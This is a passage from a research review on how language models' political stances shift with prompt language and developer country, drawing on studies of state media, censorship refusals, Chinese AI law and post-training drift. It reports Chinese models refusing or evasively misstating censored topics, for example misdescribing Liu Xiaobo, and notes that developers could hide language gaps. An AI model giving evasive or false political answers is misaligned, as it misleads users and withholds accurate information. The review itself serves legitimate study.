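If state control of the press causes these gaps, they should also appear in other countries where the government controls the news. Waight and colleagues looked for languages with at least 70% of their speakers in one country, because a single government can then influence much of what people write in the language. This gave them 37 countries, from Turkmenistan and Vietnam to Norway and Iceland. They asked four models around 134 questions about each country's government, institutions and leaders, in both English and the national language. A model then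 judged which answer was more favourable to the country.

The answer in the national language was more often the more favourable one in countries with less press freedom. In the countries with the freest press, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the GPT models were sometimes more critical in the national language. Waight and colleagues connect this to research suggesting that competition between news outlets increases demand for negative news. In the 2026 rerun of 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favourable answers was −0.89, so press freedom statistically accounts for about 79% of the variation between countries.

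Countries with a controlled press also tend to differ from Norway in other ways. Many are poorer, and their languages have less text online, so models may write poorly in those languages and default to bland praise. If so, the models should also have praised other countries in those languages. The researchers asked about the United States and China in each language and didn't find the same trend, which makes this explanation unlikely.

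A gap can also come from the English answers. English-language writers are much harsher about Turkmenistan's government than about Norway's, so Turkmen answers could look favourable only by comparison. Waight and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared against Spanish and then Chinese instead of English, and when they used other measures of media freedom. They still describe the result as correlational, and rely on the Chinese case for evidence about the cause.

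### Political training in English, tested in five languages

Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found almost the opposite in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. They used the same 239 statements from European voting-advice tools that were later used to test base models. They started with 15 ordinary assistants, which they call "unaligned" because the models had not yet had extra political training. They first tested whether each model's position stayed the same when the wording changed, and kept only the six that passed at least half of these tests: Phi 3.5, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya 23, Mixtral, Command R and GPT-3.5.

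A regression showed no significant overall difference between English and any other language. The main exception was environmental protection, which the models supported more in German, Spanish and Italian than in English. In separate tests of each model, only Command R, Aya and GPT-3.5 had significant differences between languages, and only on the environment and the welfare state. The differences between models were much larger than those between languages.

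Surveys show that the average political position varies considerably between European countries, but the models didn't reproduce this variation. However, each model might have a separate set of positions in each language that match only by coincidence. Weeber and colleagues therefore trained two of the models, Phi 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, on English text alone to shift their positions left or right.

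The researchers took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language party manifestos and turned each into a question asking whether the model agreed. They used each question twice, with the two answers in either order, which made 20,000 examples. They then trained the models with DPO. For the left-wing version of a model, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones, and for the right-wing version it was the reverse. Agreeing was the preferred answer in half of the examples, so a model couldn't succeed by learning to agree with everything.

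The training moved answers in all five languages by almost the same amount. Afterwards, Phi had no significant gaps between languages, while the right-wing version of Llama had one, on the welfare state. The shift to the right was larger than the shift to the left because both models had started out on the left. When the researchers asked for opinionated summaries instead, almost all the models still leaned left, though the right-trained ones leaned least.

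If post-training in English moves French and German answers equally, it can't create a gap between them or remove one that the model learned from its corpus. But all five languages use the Latin alphabet and have plenty of training text, and Weeber and colleagues warn that Chinese or Arabic might behave differently. They also can't tell whether the transfer happens because the models process everything partly in English or because all the languages are closely connected inside the model.

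### The Political Compass in English, Spanish and French

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (October 2026), Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri found that models' scores differed between Western languages. They gave the 62 Compass statements to five models, four times in each language, and sent every statement separately so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. The table lists the economic score first and the social score second. Negative economic scores are left-wing, and negative social scores are libertarian.

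| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.7, −3.9 | −3.5, −3.2 | −0.9, +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | −5.7, −5.3 | −5.7, −6.7 | −6.6, −7.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.7, −6.1 | −5.8, −6.7 | −7.4, −6.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −6.3, −6.0 | −6.3, −6.4 | −6.0, −6.7 |
| Mistral Large | −4.9, −5.3 | −6.6, −6.6 | −6.2, −7.4 |

All the economic scores are left of centre, and 14 of the 15 social scores are libertarian, the exception being GPT-3.5 in French. Some models still moved enough between languages to change how they compare with others. Mistral Large was the least left-wing of the five on economics in English and the most left-wing in Spanish. Four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order in Spanish or French compared with English, though some of these pairs were nearly tied in English.

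The models didn't all shift in the same direction. In French, GPT-3.5 moved 4.8 points to the right on economics, while GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large moved 0.9 to 1.7 points to the left. If French web text were further right than English web text, and the models had all learned from similar web pages, they should all have moved right. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 come from the same company, and French political writing is unlikely to have changed enough between the two to explain the reversal. Differences in post-training, or in how well each model handles French, are more plausible causes.

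These results conflict with those of Weeber and colleagues partly because the two studies measured political views differently. GPT-3.5, which was in both studies, had the largest shifts on the Compass but significant gaps on only two of the eight policy issues in the voting-advice test. The Compass gives more weight to "strongly disagree" than to "disagree" on many items, while Weeber and colleagues recorded only agreement or disagreement. A model that holds the same position more firmly in French would therefore move on the Compass but not in the voting-advice test. Weeber and colleagues had also removed the models whose answers changed most with the wording. Levy Yeyati and colleagues also tried a different political questionnaire and again found language differences, but some differed in size or even direction from those on the Compass.

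### Taiwan in two languages and two scripts

Beijing and Taipei disagree about whether Taiwan is a country, so Chinese-language text contains two incompatible official positions. Ko tested 17 models with ten questions on whether they acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty, and 12 scored differently in Chinese and English. Among the ten American models, six scored lower in Chinese and one scored lower in English. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, for example, passed all ten questions in English and eight in Chinese. Their failed Chinese answers more often described the issue from Beijing's perspective. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o Mini passed every question in both languages.

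Three of the six Chinese models did worse in English. DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese and one in English. Ko suggests that developers may have tuned English answers to promote Beijing's position abroad, but acknowledges that this is speculative. Ko reports p = 0.046 for DeepSeek Chat's gap, using an approximation that works poorly with so few questions. The model's results differed between languages on four questions, all of which it passed only in Chinese. If each difference were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125, which is the p-value from an exact test. By that test, no model's gap on this benchmark is statistically significant.

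Some questions put to Qwen3 Max, including whether Taiwan is a country, returned a server error instead of an answer. Alibaba or the service that Ko used may have blocked these questions before they reached the model. If such a filter treated languages differently, the result would look like a language gap in the model even though neither pretraining nor post-training had caused it.

Ko wrote the Chinese questions in Traditional characters, which are used in Taiwan and Hong Kong, rather than the Simplified characters of mainland China. Another possible explanation for the Chinese models' better scores in Chinese is therefore that the script led them to draw on text written in Taiwan. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) reports that a sentence about Taiwan draws answers closer to Beijing's position in Simplified characters than in Traditional ones, as Hsiao had reported in an earlier study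 of commercial models. Changing the script doesn't change the words or their meaning, so a bad translation can't explain the difference. "Chinese culture" doesn't explain it well either, unless the explanation distinguishes Taiwan from the mainland.

Post-training can also break the link between Traditional characters and Taiwanese positions. Global Voices' *Taiwan struggles to combat Chinese influence in its generative AI tools* (2024) describes a chatbot from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, that shocked the public by giving pro-Beijing answers. The researcher had fine-tuned Llama 2 on mainland Chinese data converted from Simplified to Traditional characters. Academia Sinica took the chatbot offline and blamed inadequate and biased training data. Someone who tested only the finished chatbot might have concluded that Traditional Chinese web text favoured Beijing.

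### Other explanations of a gap

English-heavy post-training is the most serious alternative to the training text as an explanation for differences between languages. Suppose a base model has log-odds of +1 in favour of the Chinese government in both English and Chinese. The developer then uses English examples to train it to be more critical, which lowers the log-odds by 2 in English but only 1 in Chinese. The assistant now has log-odds of −1 in English and 0 in Chinese, and post-training created the whole gap. The result for 37 countries could arise in the same way if developers trained models to criticise authoritarian governments in English and the training carried over poorly to Turkmen or Vietnamese.

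Companies have a reason to work harder on a model's political answers in English. Levy Yeyati and colleagues point out that regulators and researchers test these answers almost exclusively in English, and that users can't see what a chatbot tells speakers of another language. Weeber and colleagues' results suggest that the extra work on English wouldn't produce much of a gap between English and German. Transfer to Chinese seems less complete, since translating the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese weakened the slant in the Llama 2 experiment.

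A developer could also hide a gap between a model's answers in different languages, for instance by having the system translate every question into English before answering. Waight and colleagues note that this would remove the visible gap but not the influence of state media on the model.

Alternatively, the model may treat the language as a clue to the user's nationality and give an answer that the user would like. Raters often reward agreement, so post-training could strengthen this habit. But such a model would also praise Denmark's government in Danish, and the gaps were small or absent in countries with a free press. Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite a study by Helwe and colleagues that gave the Compass to 15 models in 33 languages and separately assigned them nationalities. A model's scores varied about two and a half times as much across languages as across assigned nationalities. Some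 of the variation across languages could come from the machine translations, and telling a model to answer as a Turkish person isn't the same as letting it guess that the user is Turkish.

The model might instead have learned that people who write in Turkmen usually praise their government, and therefore predict that the user will too. Because this prediction about the user also comes from the training text, the two explanations are hard to separate. They also have the same practical consequence, since a government that controls what people publish would also control what the model predicts about them.

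Translation matters for individual questions but doesn't explain most of the measured gaps. Levy Yeyati and colleagues replaced the official Spanish and French versions of the Compass with new machine translations. In Spanish, the wording of 55 of the 62 statements changed. Of the 13 original shifts that were robust to the choice of statements, 12 remained robust and kept their direction. Mistral Large's economic shift in Spanish fell from 1.7 points to 1.2 and was no longer robust. Qwen's small economic difference between Spanish and French changed direction.

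Ordinary cultural differences are harder to rule out. PsyPost's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly different* reports on research by Lu Doris Zhang, Jackson G. Lu and a colleague into how a model's cultural tendencies change with the language of the prompt. If Chinese writers are more respectful of authority, a model could learn that without state media. But that respect should also make answers in Chinese kinder to the British and American governments, and there was no clear sign of this. Pride in one's own country would fit the Chinese results better, but it should also appear in free countries. The Llama 2 experiment is the most direct evidence that state media has an effect of its own, because scripted news had more effect than other Chinese text.

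Using models as judges could also distort the results, particularly when GPT-4o judges its own answers. Waight and colleagues had three research assistants label a sample of comparisons, took the majority label for each, and used these labels to correct the judges' estimates. The corrected results were similar. For GPT-3.5, the human raters' 75.3% was also close to the judge's 72.6%, although the two tests used different questions. A biased judge is therefore unlikely to have produced the gap on China. The team couldn't check the judge against people in the languages of all 37 countries, but the trend held when they changed the judge or the language in which it read the answers.

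### Gaps where the texts disagree

These studies are easier to reconcile if a model's politics change with the language mainly where writers in the two languages disagree strongly. Chinese and English text differ sharply on Xi Jinping's government, partly because censors remove criticism of it. German and English text contain similar arguments about childcare and taxes, even if the average German and British voters differ. Weeber and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary differences in public opinion aren't enough to give a model different positions in different languages.

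Lim and Röttger's writing tasks make it possible to compare topics within the same two languages. The tasks cover 60 news issues, 30 related to China and 30 to the United States. The table gives each model's net support, which is the percentage of texts wholly or mostly favourable minus the percentage wholly or mostly critical.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | Change | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | Change |
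|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +35.6 | +11.6 | +19.0 | +7.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +17.2 | +3.1 | +8.0 | +4.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | +41.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 | −8.1 |
| Qwen3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | +42.5 | −5.8 | −16.1 | −10.3 |

All four models moved much further on China-related issues than on US-related ones. Three models went from mostly critical in English to mostly favourable in Chinese. DeepSeek and Qwen became more critical on US-related issues in Chinese, so a general tendency to write more positively in Chinese can't explain this.

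The individual issues mostly fit as well. On China, the largest gaps included Xi Jinping's approach to governing, the response to Covid-19 and Chinese influence campaigns abroad. On the United States, the gaps for DeepSeek and Qwen were largest on US policy towards Taiwan and Hong Kong and US involvement in the South China Sea, where Beijing has a strong official position. "U.S. sports governance" is an exception. It had one of the five largest gaps among US-related issues for three of the models, but the Chinese wording can also mean sports management, so the models may have been writing about a different subject.

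The two lists of issues aren't fully comparable. Lim and Röttger took the China-related issues from American news and the US-related ones from Chinese news, and American outlets may cover more subjects on which the two governments clash. The table also can't show whether the gaps existed before post-training, because the texts came from assistants.

Bladon and Bent's results are weakly consistent with this explanation. They asked models about invented disputes between countries, which no one has written about in Chinese or English, and prompting in Chinese didn't reliably make the models more favourable to China. Mistral's assistant showed a preference for France only in French, which is harder to explain. The Compass shifts in French are also harder to explain, unless French and English writers disagree about markets and authority more than the voting-advice results suggest.

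Researchers could test this directly by classifying the Chinese and English documents in an open corpus by their stance on each of the 60 issues, much as Ceron and colleagues did for English text on eight policies. If the training text causes the gaps, the base model should already have the widest gaps on the issues where the Chinese and English documents differ most. If the gaps appear only after post-training, uneven post-training is the better explanation.

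## Whether models from different countries differ, and why

When an American assistant and a Chinese one answer differently, the cause is hard to isolate because the companies' training text, raters, policies and the laws they follow can all differ. Testing a single model in two languages avoids this problem. The two assistants may also be more alike than expected, because many developers draw on the same web archive and some may train their models on a competitor's answers. For example, a Chinese model trained on ChatGPT's answers could pick up American habits that its developers did not choose.

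A difference between models from different countries therefore doesn't point to one stage of training. This is true even when a regulator caused the difference, because regulators can demand changes at any stage, or to the filters applied to finished answers. The comparisons are still useful when they hold some of these factors constant, or when the models differ on some topics but not others.

### Portraits of political figures

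In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) compared 19 models from eight countries, using answers collected in November and December 2024. They asked each model to describe 3,991 public figures, including politicians, activists and writers, with prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden" that didn't ask for an opinion. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked what its writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive". They repeated this in as many of the six official UN languages as each model supported.

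The researchers had GPT-4 tag each person with political positions, such as support for the European Union or opposition to it. A model's average score for the people with each of the 61 tags formed its political profile. A single axis, which the researchers describe as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation between profiles. Answers in English, French and Spanish were towards the progressive end, and answers in Arabic, Chinese and Russian were towards the other. A second axis, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar, free-market world, accounted for 11.3%.

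The profiles also differed by region. Western models were relatively favourable to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Jais, from the United Arab Emirates, and Silma, from Saudi Arabia, were relatively unfavourable to the same people and were at the far conservative end. Russian models favoured supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union, and Chinese models were least favourable to critics of China. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*) that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation".

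Some of the regional difference must come from language. Each region's profile averages over all its combinations of model and language, and the mix of languages differs by region. The three Russian models support only Russian and English, so half of their results are in Russian, while only five of the 42 combinations from the nine American and European models are. If every model gave pro-Russian figures a score of 0.60 in Russian and 0.50 in any other language, the Russian models would average 0.55 and the Western ones about 0.51, even though all the models behaved identically.

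Buyl and colleagues recognise that language and region are hard to separate. Their most striking comparison changes both, setting Chinese models questioned in Chinese against American models questioned in English. The American group rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably. The people whom the Chinese group favoured most were mainly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison may fairly reflect what users in the two countries see, but it can't show how much of the gap is due to the developer.

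Asking each model to grade its own text adds another ambiguity. A Chinese model might describe a dissident neutrally, then give the person a low score because it interprets the word "dissident" as criticism. The researchers regard both the description and the grading as part of a model's ideology. Measuring only what users read would require using one judge for all 19 models.

Buyl and colleagues conclude that developers' design choices matter as well as the text available in each language. Those choices include which documents go into the corpus, so the conclusion is compatible with the view that the training text determines a model's political values. They say they did not try to identify causes, because most companies publish too little about how they build their models.

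### Differences within one country

If a country's culture or law determined its models' politics, large companies in the same country should produce similar models. Buyl and colleagues tested this by comparing American models questioned in English. Holding the language constant makes this comparison cleaner than the one between regions. Of these models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, rather than falling between the two as their companies' reputations might suggest.

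The Chinese models showed a similar split when questioned in Chinese. Compared with the others, Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured people associated with economic planning and was more supportive of China and Russia. Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and was more supportive of the United States and Europe. The researchers suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market while Alibaba wants to do well on international leaderboards. Chinese law can't explain this split, and the companies' corpora may differ as much as their post-training.

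This result is hard to reconcile with Bladon and Bent's forced-choice probe, in which Qwen 2.5 was the only one of four Chinese assistants that clearly favoured China. Qwen could be called the most or the least patriotic Chinese model, depending on which study is cited. However, Buyl and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, about ten times the size of the one in the probe, and compared it only with other Chinese models. The two tests also covered different subjects.

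American models also differ in how they react to foreign governments. In *Geopolitical alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) varied which country endorsed the same policy. Claude Sonnet was the most sensitive to Chinese and Russian endorsement of security policies, while Gemini heavily marked down even economic policies that China or Russia endorsed.

In June 2026, The Economist published a map of the values of 25 models, based on their answers to the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that researchers have used in about 100 countries since 1981. The map has two axes, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor, OpenAI's GPT-4o and China's DeepSeek R1 were very close together, and a Gemini model was next to a Qwen model. But DeepSeek R1 and the later DeepSeek V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the secular–traditional axis.

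Tunguz attributes the close match between some models' answers to shared training data and similar raters, and the split within DeepSeek to different post-training. The map provides no evidence for either explanation, and DeepSeek could also have changed its training data between the two models. The split does show that one company under one government can release models with very different answers, so a label such as "Chinese values" needs evidence from more than one model. In an interview in Smith School of Business' *The culture clash with AI bots*, a researcher described tests from February 2025 in which the French Mistral, the American Claude and the Chinese DeepSeek all gave answers that put unusual emphasis on following rules.

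### Foreign models with American answers

Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people from both countries. They used 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia or the death penalty can be justified, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral foundations such as loyalty, equality and purity. They gave each model each set of questions 20 times in each of six conditions, varying the language and whether the prompt called the model Chinese, American or neither.

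The researchers adjusted for any general tendency to give high or low ratings, then used cosine similarity to compare the pattern of each model's ratings with each person's. On the moral questionnaire, all 20 models were closer to the Americans than to the Chinese people. The same was true on the values survey for all 15 models that answered every question, and their similarity to Americans was 0.30 higher on average. The developer's country hardly changed this gap. The regression implies a gap of about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones.

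The moral questionnaire is a weaker test because it doesn't separate the two populations well. Even the Chinese participants' average answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to those of other Chinese people. The values survey does separate the populations, but none of its 19 questions are about the Communist Party, Taiwan or protest. A Chinese company has little reason to fear its regulator over a chatbot's answers on the topics it does cover, such as divorce.

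A similar pattern appears on the Political Compass. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* gave the test to seven open models, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Aya, in 14 languages with 11 paraphrases of each statement. Larger models scored further towards the libertarian left, although the results varied between languages and model families.

More surprisingly, GigaChat, a model from Russia's state-controlled bank Sberbank, chose the American view 64% of the time in disputes between the United States and the Soviet Union. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues, 2025) tested GigaChat and three other models on 109 events from historical disputes between the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union. For each event, the models were given a neutral description and a statement of each side's view, without the side's name. They had to say which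 view was correct, or that both were equally correct or both wrong.

The table gives the results for disputes between the United States and China, first without and then with each view labeled by country. The remaining answers were that both views were wrong.

| Model | Chose US view | Chose Chinese view | Both correct | Chose US view, countries named | Both correct, countries named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
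| GPT-4o-mini (US) | 81% | 19% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| GigaChat-Max (Russia) | 71% | 14% | 14% | 14% | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (China) | 31% | 21% | 38% | 24% | 62% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 29% | 24% | 43% | 38% | 21% |

The two American models differed more from each other than Llama did from Qwen. GigaChat behaved much like GPT-4o-mini when the prompt didn't show which country held which view, but its preference for the American side disappeared when the countries were named. If it had simply favoured the United States, naming the countries should have made no difference or strengthened the preference. It may instead have favoured the wording of the American statements, and responded more cautiously when the names revealed a dispute between governments. Salnikov and colleagues took the events mostly from Wikipedia and drafted some of the viewpoints with Grok, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini before editing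 them, so the American statements may have been closer to what a model would write.

There were only 14 of these disputes, and the researchers ran each one three times, so 71% means 30 answers out of 42. One of the researchers works at Sber AI, which belongs to the same group as GigaChat's developer. The published prompt is in English, whereas Yandex's Alice blamed Ukraine for the war when it answered in Russian. *Российские ученые изучили культурный код ИИ* (Герцен, 2026), an article in the Russian magazine *Profile*, describes a study by Russian researchers. The study found that GigaChat and YandexGPT reproduce the Russian context more accurately than foreign models because their developers align them inside Russia. But it also found that the language of the question affected answers more than the choice of model.

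When Salnikov and colleagues told the models to answer as a "Chinese patriot", all four chose the Chinese view at least 93% of the time. Even the American models could recognise and adopt it, as the selection view predicts. By default, the American models and Qwen seldom chose it.

Models built to represent a region don't always differ from others in the expected direction. Teuken, a German model intended to reflect European values better than English-centred models do, was an outlier in Buyl and colleagues' results when it answered in French and Spanish. Like Gemini, it was at the progressive end, but it was less critical of China than Gemini. Teuken's developers chose both its pretraining corpus and its post-training with Europe in mind, so the result doesn't show which of them caused its position.

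### What Chinese models decline to discuss

Chinese and American models differ much more clearly on subjects that Beijing censors. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the topics from events censored on social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. The prompts were short and neutral, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu". They asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations.

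The table shows the results in Chinese. Lengths are in characters and exclude refusals. Ranges cover different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is.

| Model | Country | Year | Refused | Length of other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 2023 | 60% | 337 |
| DeepSeek | China | 2025 | 36% | 386–425 |
| Ernie Bot | China | 2023 | 32% | 244–251 |
| ChatGLM | China | 2023 | 10% | 447 |
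| Llama 2 | US | 2023 | Under 3% | 318 |
| Llama 2 uncensored | US | 2023 | 2.8% | 328 |
| GPT-3.5 | US | 2023 | 0% | 513–518 |
| GPT-4 | US | 2023 | Under 3% | 382–390 |
| GPT-4o | US | 2025 | 0% | 965–998 |

The difference in refusals is the strongest result, since even ChatGLM refused more than three times as often as any American model. The difference in length is less convincing. Pan and Xu report that Chinese models still wrote less on average after they removed the refusals, but that gap depends heavily on GPT-4o, which wrote far more than any other model. Without GPT-4o, the Chinese models average about 360 characters and the American ones about 390, and ChatGLM wrote more than GPT-4.

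Error rates also vary by model. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, and Ernie Bot's rate was almost 12 percentage points above GPT-3.5's. BaiChuan and ChatGLM had rates of around 8%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%. Some of the errors look like evasion. One model answered a question about internet censorship with the claim that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and didn't mention the Great Firewall. Another described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. That could come from a deliberate falsehood in the training data, but it also resembles the false answers that models produce about people missing from their training data.

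### Ignorance, habit or instruction

Pan and Xu think Chinese models refuse more questions than American ones because Chinese companies restrict them to comply with the law. The refusals could instead come from the training data, since decades of censorship have removed much of the Chinese web's text about protests and dissidents. To test this, Pan and Xu also asked their questions in English. If gaps in Chinese text caused the refusals, Chinese models should refuse much less in English. Every model did refuse more in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models.

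The comparison counts against one version of the text explanation, in which a model avoids a topic in Chinese but not in English because Chinese web pages leave it out. It doesn't test whether the company removed political pages in every language before pretraining, which would affect answers in both languages. But web pages rarely contain refusals, whatever their politics, so a model that has never read about a protest is more likely to invent an account of it than to refuse to answer, unless later training has taught it to refuse.

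Pan and Xu's other comparison uses 30 questions, out of the 145, that they considered less sensitive because the government allows some discussion of the topic or promotes its own account. These include questions about Xi Jinping, the Great Famine, the Charity Law and George Orwell's *1984*. The Chinese models refused far fewer of them, and the gap with the American models narrowed. A general tendency to refuse, a shortage of computing power or different customers should have affected the answers to these questions too.

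However, Pan and Xu checked that a topic was less sensitive by searching for it on Baidu, the censored Chinese search engine. The 30 less sensitive topics are therefore also the ones on which Chinese text is plentiful, while many of the others are obscure, such as a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu. Because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a refusal, a model that has learned to admit ignorance would refuse more often on the obscure topics even without political instructions. Their comparison therefore can't show whether a model refused because a topic was forbidden or because it was unfamiliar.

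BaiChuan most often refused questions about democratic movements, including the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, followed by ethnic issues. The Tiananmen protests are among the best-documented events in modern Chinese history, at least outside China, and a model that can read English would normally have learned about them. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation for refusing to discuss them, though it might explain a refusal about Pantu. Adding questions about obscure but harmless Chinese events to the existing 145 would show how many of the other refusals ignorance explains.

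The timing of the rules provides weaker evidence. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four, was released before China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023, and the other three were released after. But this is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain why it refused less.

Their result also seems to contradict the evidence that language matters more than the developer. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu gave versions of GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 items from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered by language more than by model. The two findings are mostly compatible if refusals and opinions have different sources.

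| Study | What it measured | Effect of language | Effect of developer's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslett and colleagues | Similarity to people of the matching nationality, values survey | 0.042 | 0.008 |
| Haslett and colleagues | The same, moral questionnaire | 0.017 | 0.004 |
| Lim and Röttger | Net support in texts on China-related issues | 34 points | 17 points |
| Pan and Xu | Refusals on Chinese politics | Smaller | Much larger |

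The figures for Lim and Röttger are averages calculated from their results for two American and two Chinese models. On ordinary moral questions, the developer's country made almost no difference. It mattered more on China-related issues, especially in Chinese, where the gap between the two countries' models was 24 points, compared with 9 in English. The country mattered more than the language only for refusals. These results are consistent with models getting their opinions largely from text that companies everywhere share, and Chinese companies adding restrictions on subjects their government cares about. They don't rule out that the companies also changed the models' opinions, since training a model to avoid criticism of Beijing could also make its remaining answers more favourable.

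Pan and Xu's evidence on refusals is also getting old. Seven of their nine models date from 2023, and the other two from 2025. DeepSeek's refusal rate suggests that refusals continued after the first generation of Chinese chatbots, but one model isn't enough to tell whether they have become more or less common.

### What Chinese law requires

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services apply to services that companies offer to the public. As Pan and Xu summarise them, Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits, among other things, content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or encourages separatism. Article 17 requires services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before release. The Cyberspace Administration of China,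 the internet regulator, reported that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, including those on cybersecurity and data.

These duties can affect every stage at which a model acquires its political behaviour:

- companies must make sure that their training data is lawful, which can change both the pretraining corpus and the examples used later;
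- they must retrain a model that produces illegal content, which in practice would usually mean more post-training;
- they must screen content, which they can do with a filter that never touches the model's weights.

The regulator has enforced more than one of these. It ran a campaign against the misuse of AI from April to July 2025, then reported that BaiChuan had stopped using questionable data sources and adopted strict standards for collecting web pages. It also reported that other companies, including 360, had improved their systems for blocking politically sensitive content. Changing the data sources affects what a future model learns in pretraining, while blocking content affects only what users see.

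Inspecting a finished service doesn't show which of these methods a company used. If a chatbot refuses a regulator's question about Tiananmen, the company passes whether it cleaned the corpus, trained the model to refuse or blocked the word with a filter. Changing the corpus means pretraining the model again, which costs much more than changing a filter or the post-training, so companies have a reason to comply late in the process. Testing base versions of Chinese models could show whether they do, but Bladon and Bent's comparison of base models and assistants left out the censored topics.

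Some evidence suggests that the restrictions are in the weights and not only in filters. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen3 8B with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a crosscoder, a tool that describes both models' activity with one list of features (patterns that often correspond to a recognisable topic or behaviour). They reserved part of the list for features found in only one model. They did not set the tool up to look for politics, but they labelled one of the features exclusive to Qwen as alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and one of those exclusive to Llama as American exceptionalism.

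The researchers could switch censorship and pro-government answers on or off by strengthening or weakening the Qwen feature. If a model discusses a banned subject once such a feature is weakened, a lack of training text on the subject probably did not cause its earlier silence. Strengthening the Llama feature produced claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no effect they could interpret. They found the same kind of party-alignment feature in a DeepSeek model, but DeepSeek had built that model on Qwen3, so this finding is not independent evidence about a second Chinese company.

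Jiralerspong and Bricken compared only post-trained models, so the Qwen feature could come from pretraining, post-training or both. Crosscoders can also compare a base model with its post-trained version, which would help show when such a feature appears.

A refusal trained into Qwen's weights reaches anyone who downloads them, inside or outside China, while a filter on Alibaba's servers affects only people who use Alibaba's service. Pan and Xu warn that foreign companies could pass on Chinese censorship without realising it, and they point to concerns about GeoGPT, a chatbot for geologists built on Qwen.

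## Which step of post-training sets the values

A company that wants to change its chatbot's political answers has to decide which step of post-training to change. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with preference optimisation by testing models repeatedly during training instead of only at the end. They started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.

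Their 550 test questions cover 11 topics, including immigration, abortion and the death penalty. The questions come from a collection of prompts by people in 75 countries, and questions such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" call for a judgement. At each checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the model wrote five answers to every question. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o for 93% of 25,000 answers.

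### Drift magnitude and drift time

Averaging these probabilities over a topic gives the model's share of supporting, neutral and opposing answers. Let v_s(t) be the share of stance s at checkpoint t. The drift magnitude between checkpoint t and a later checkpoint t′ is

M_s(t, t′) = v_s(t′) − v_s(t).

If a model's support for immigration rises from 20% to 50%, the drift magnitude for support is +0.30. The magnitudes for the three stances add up to zero because the stances' shares always total 100%.

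Drift time measures how early a change happens. It is the fraction of weight updates completed when the share first comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value. A share that gets there after 600 of 6,000 updates has a drift time of 0.1. When the magnitude is close to zero, the drift time means little, because the highest or lowest value may only be noise.

### What supervised fine-tuning changed

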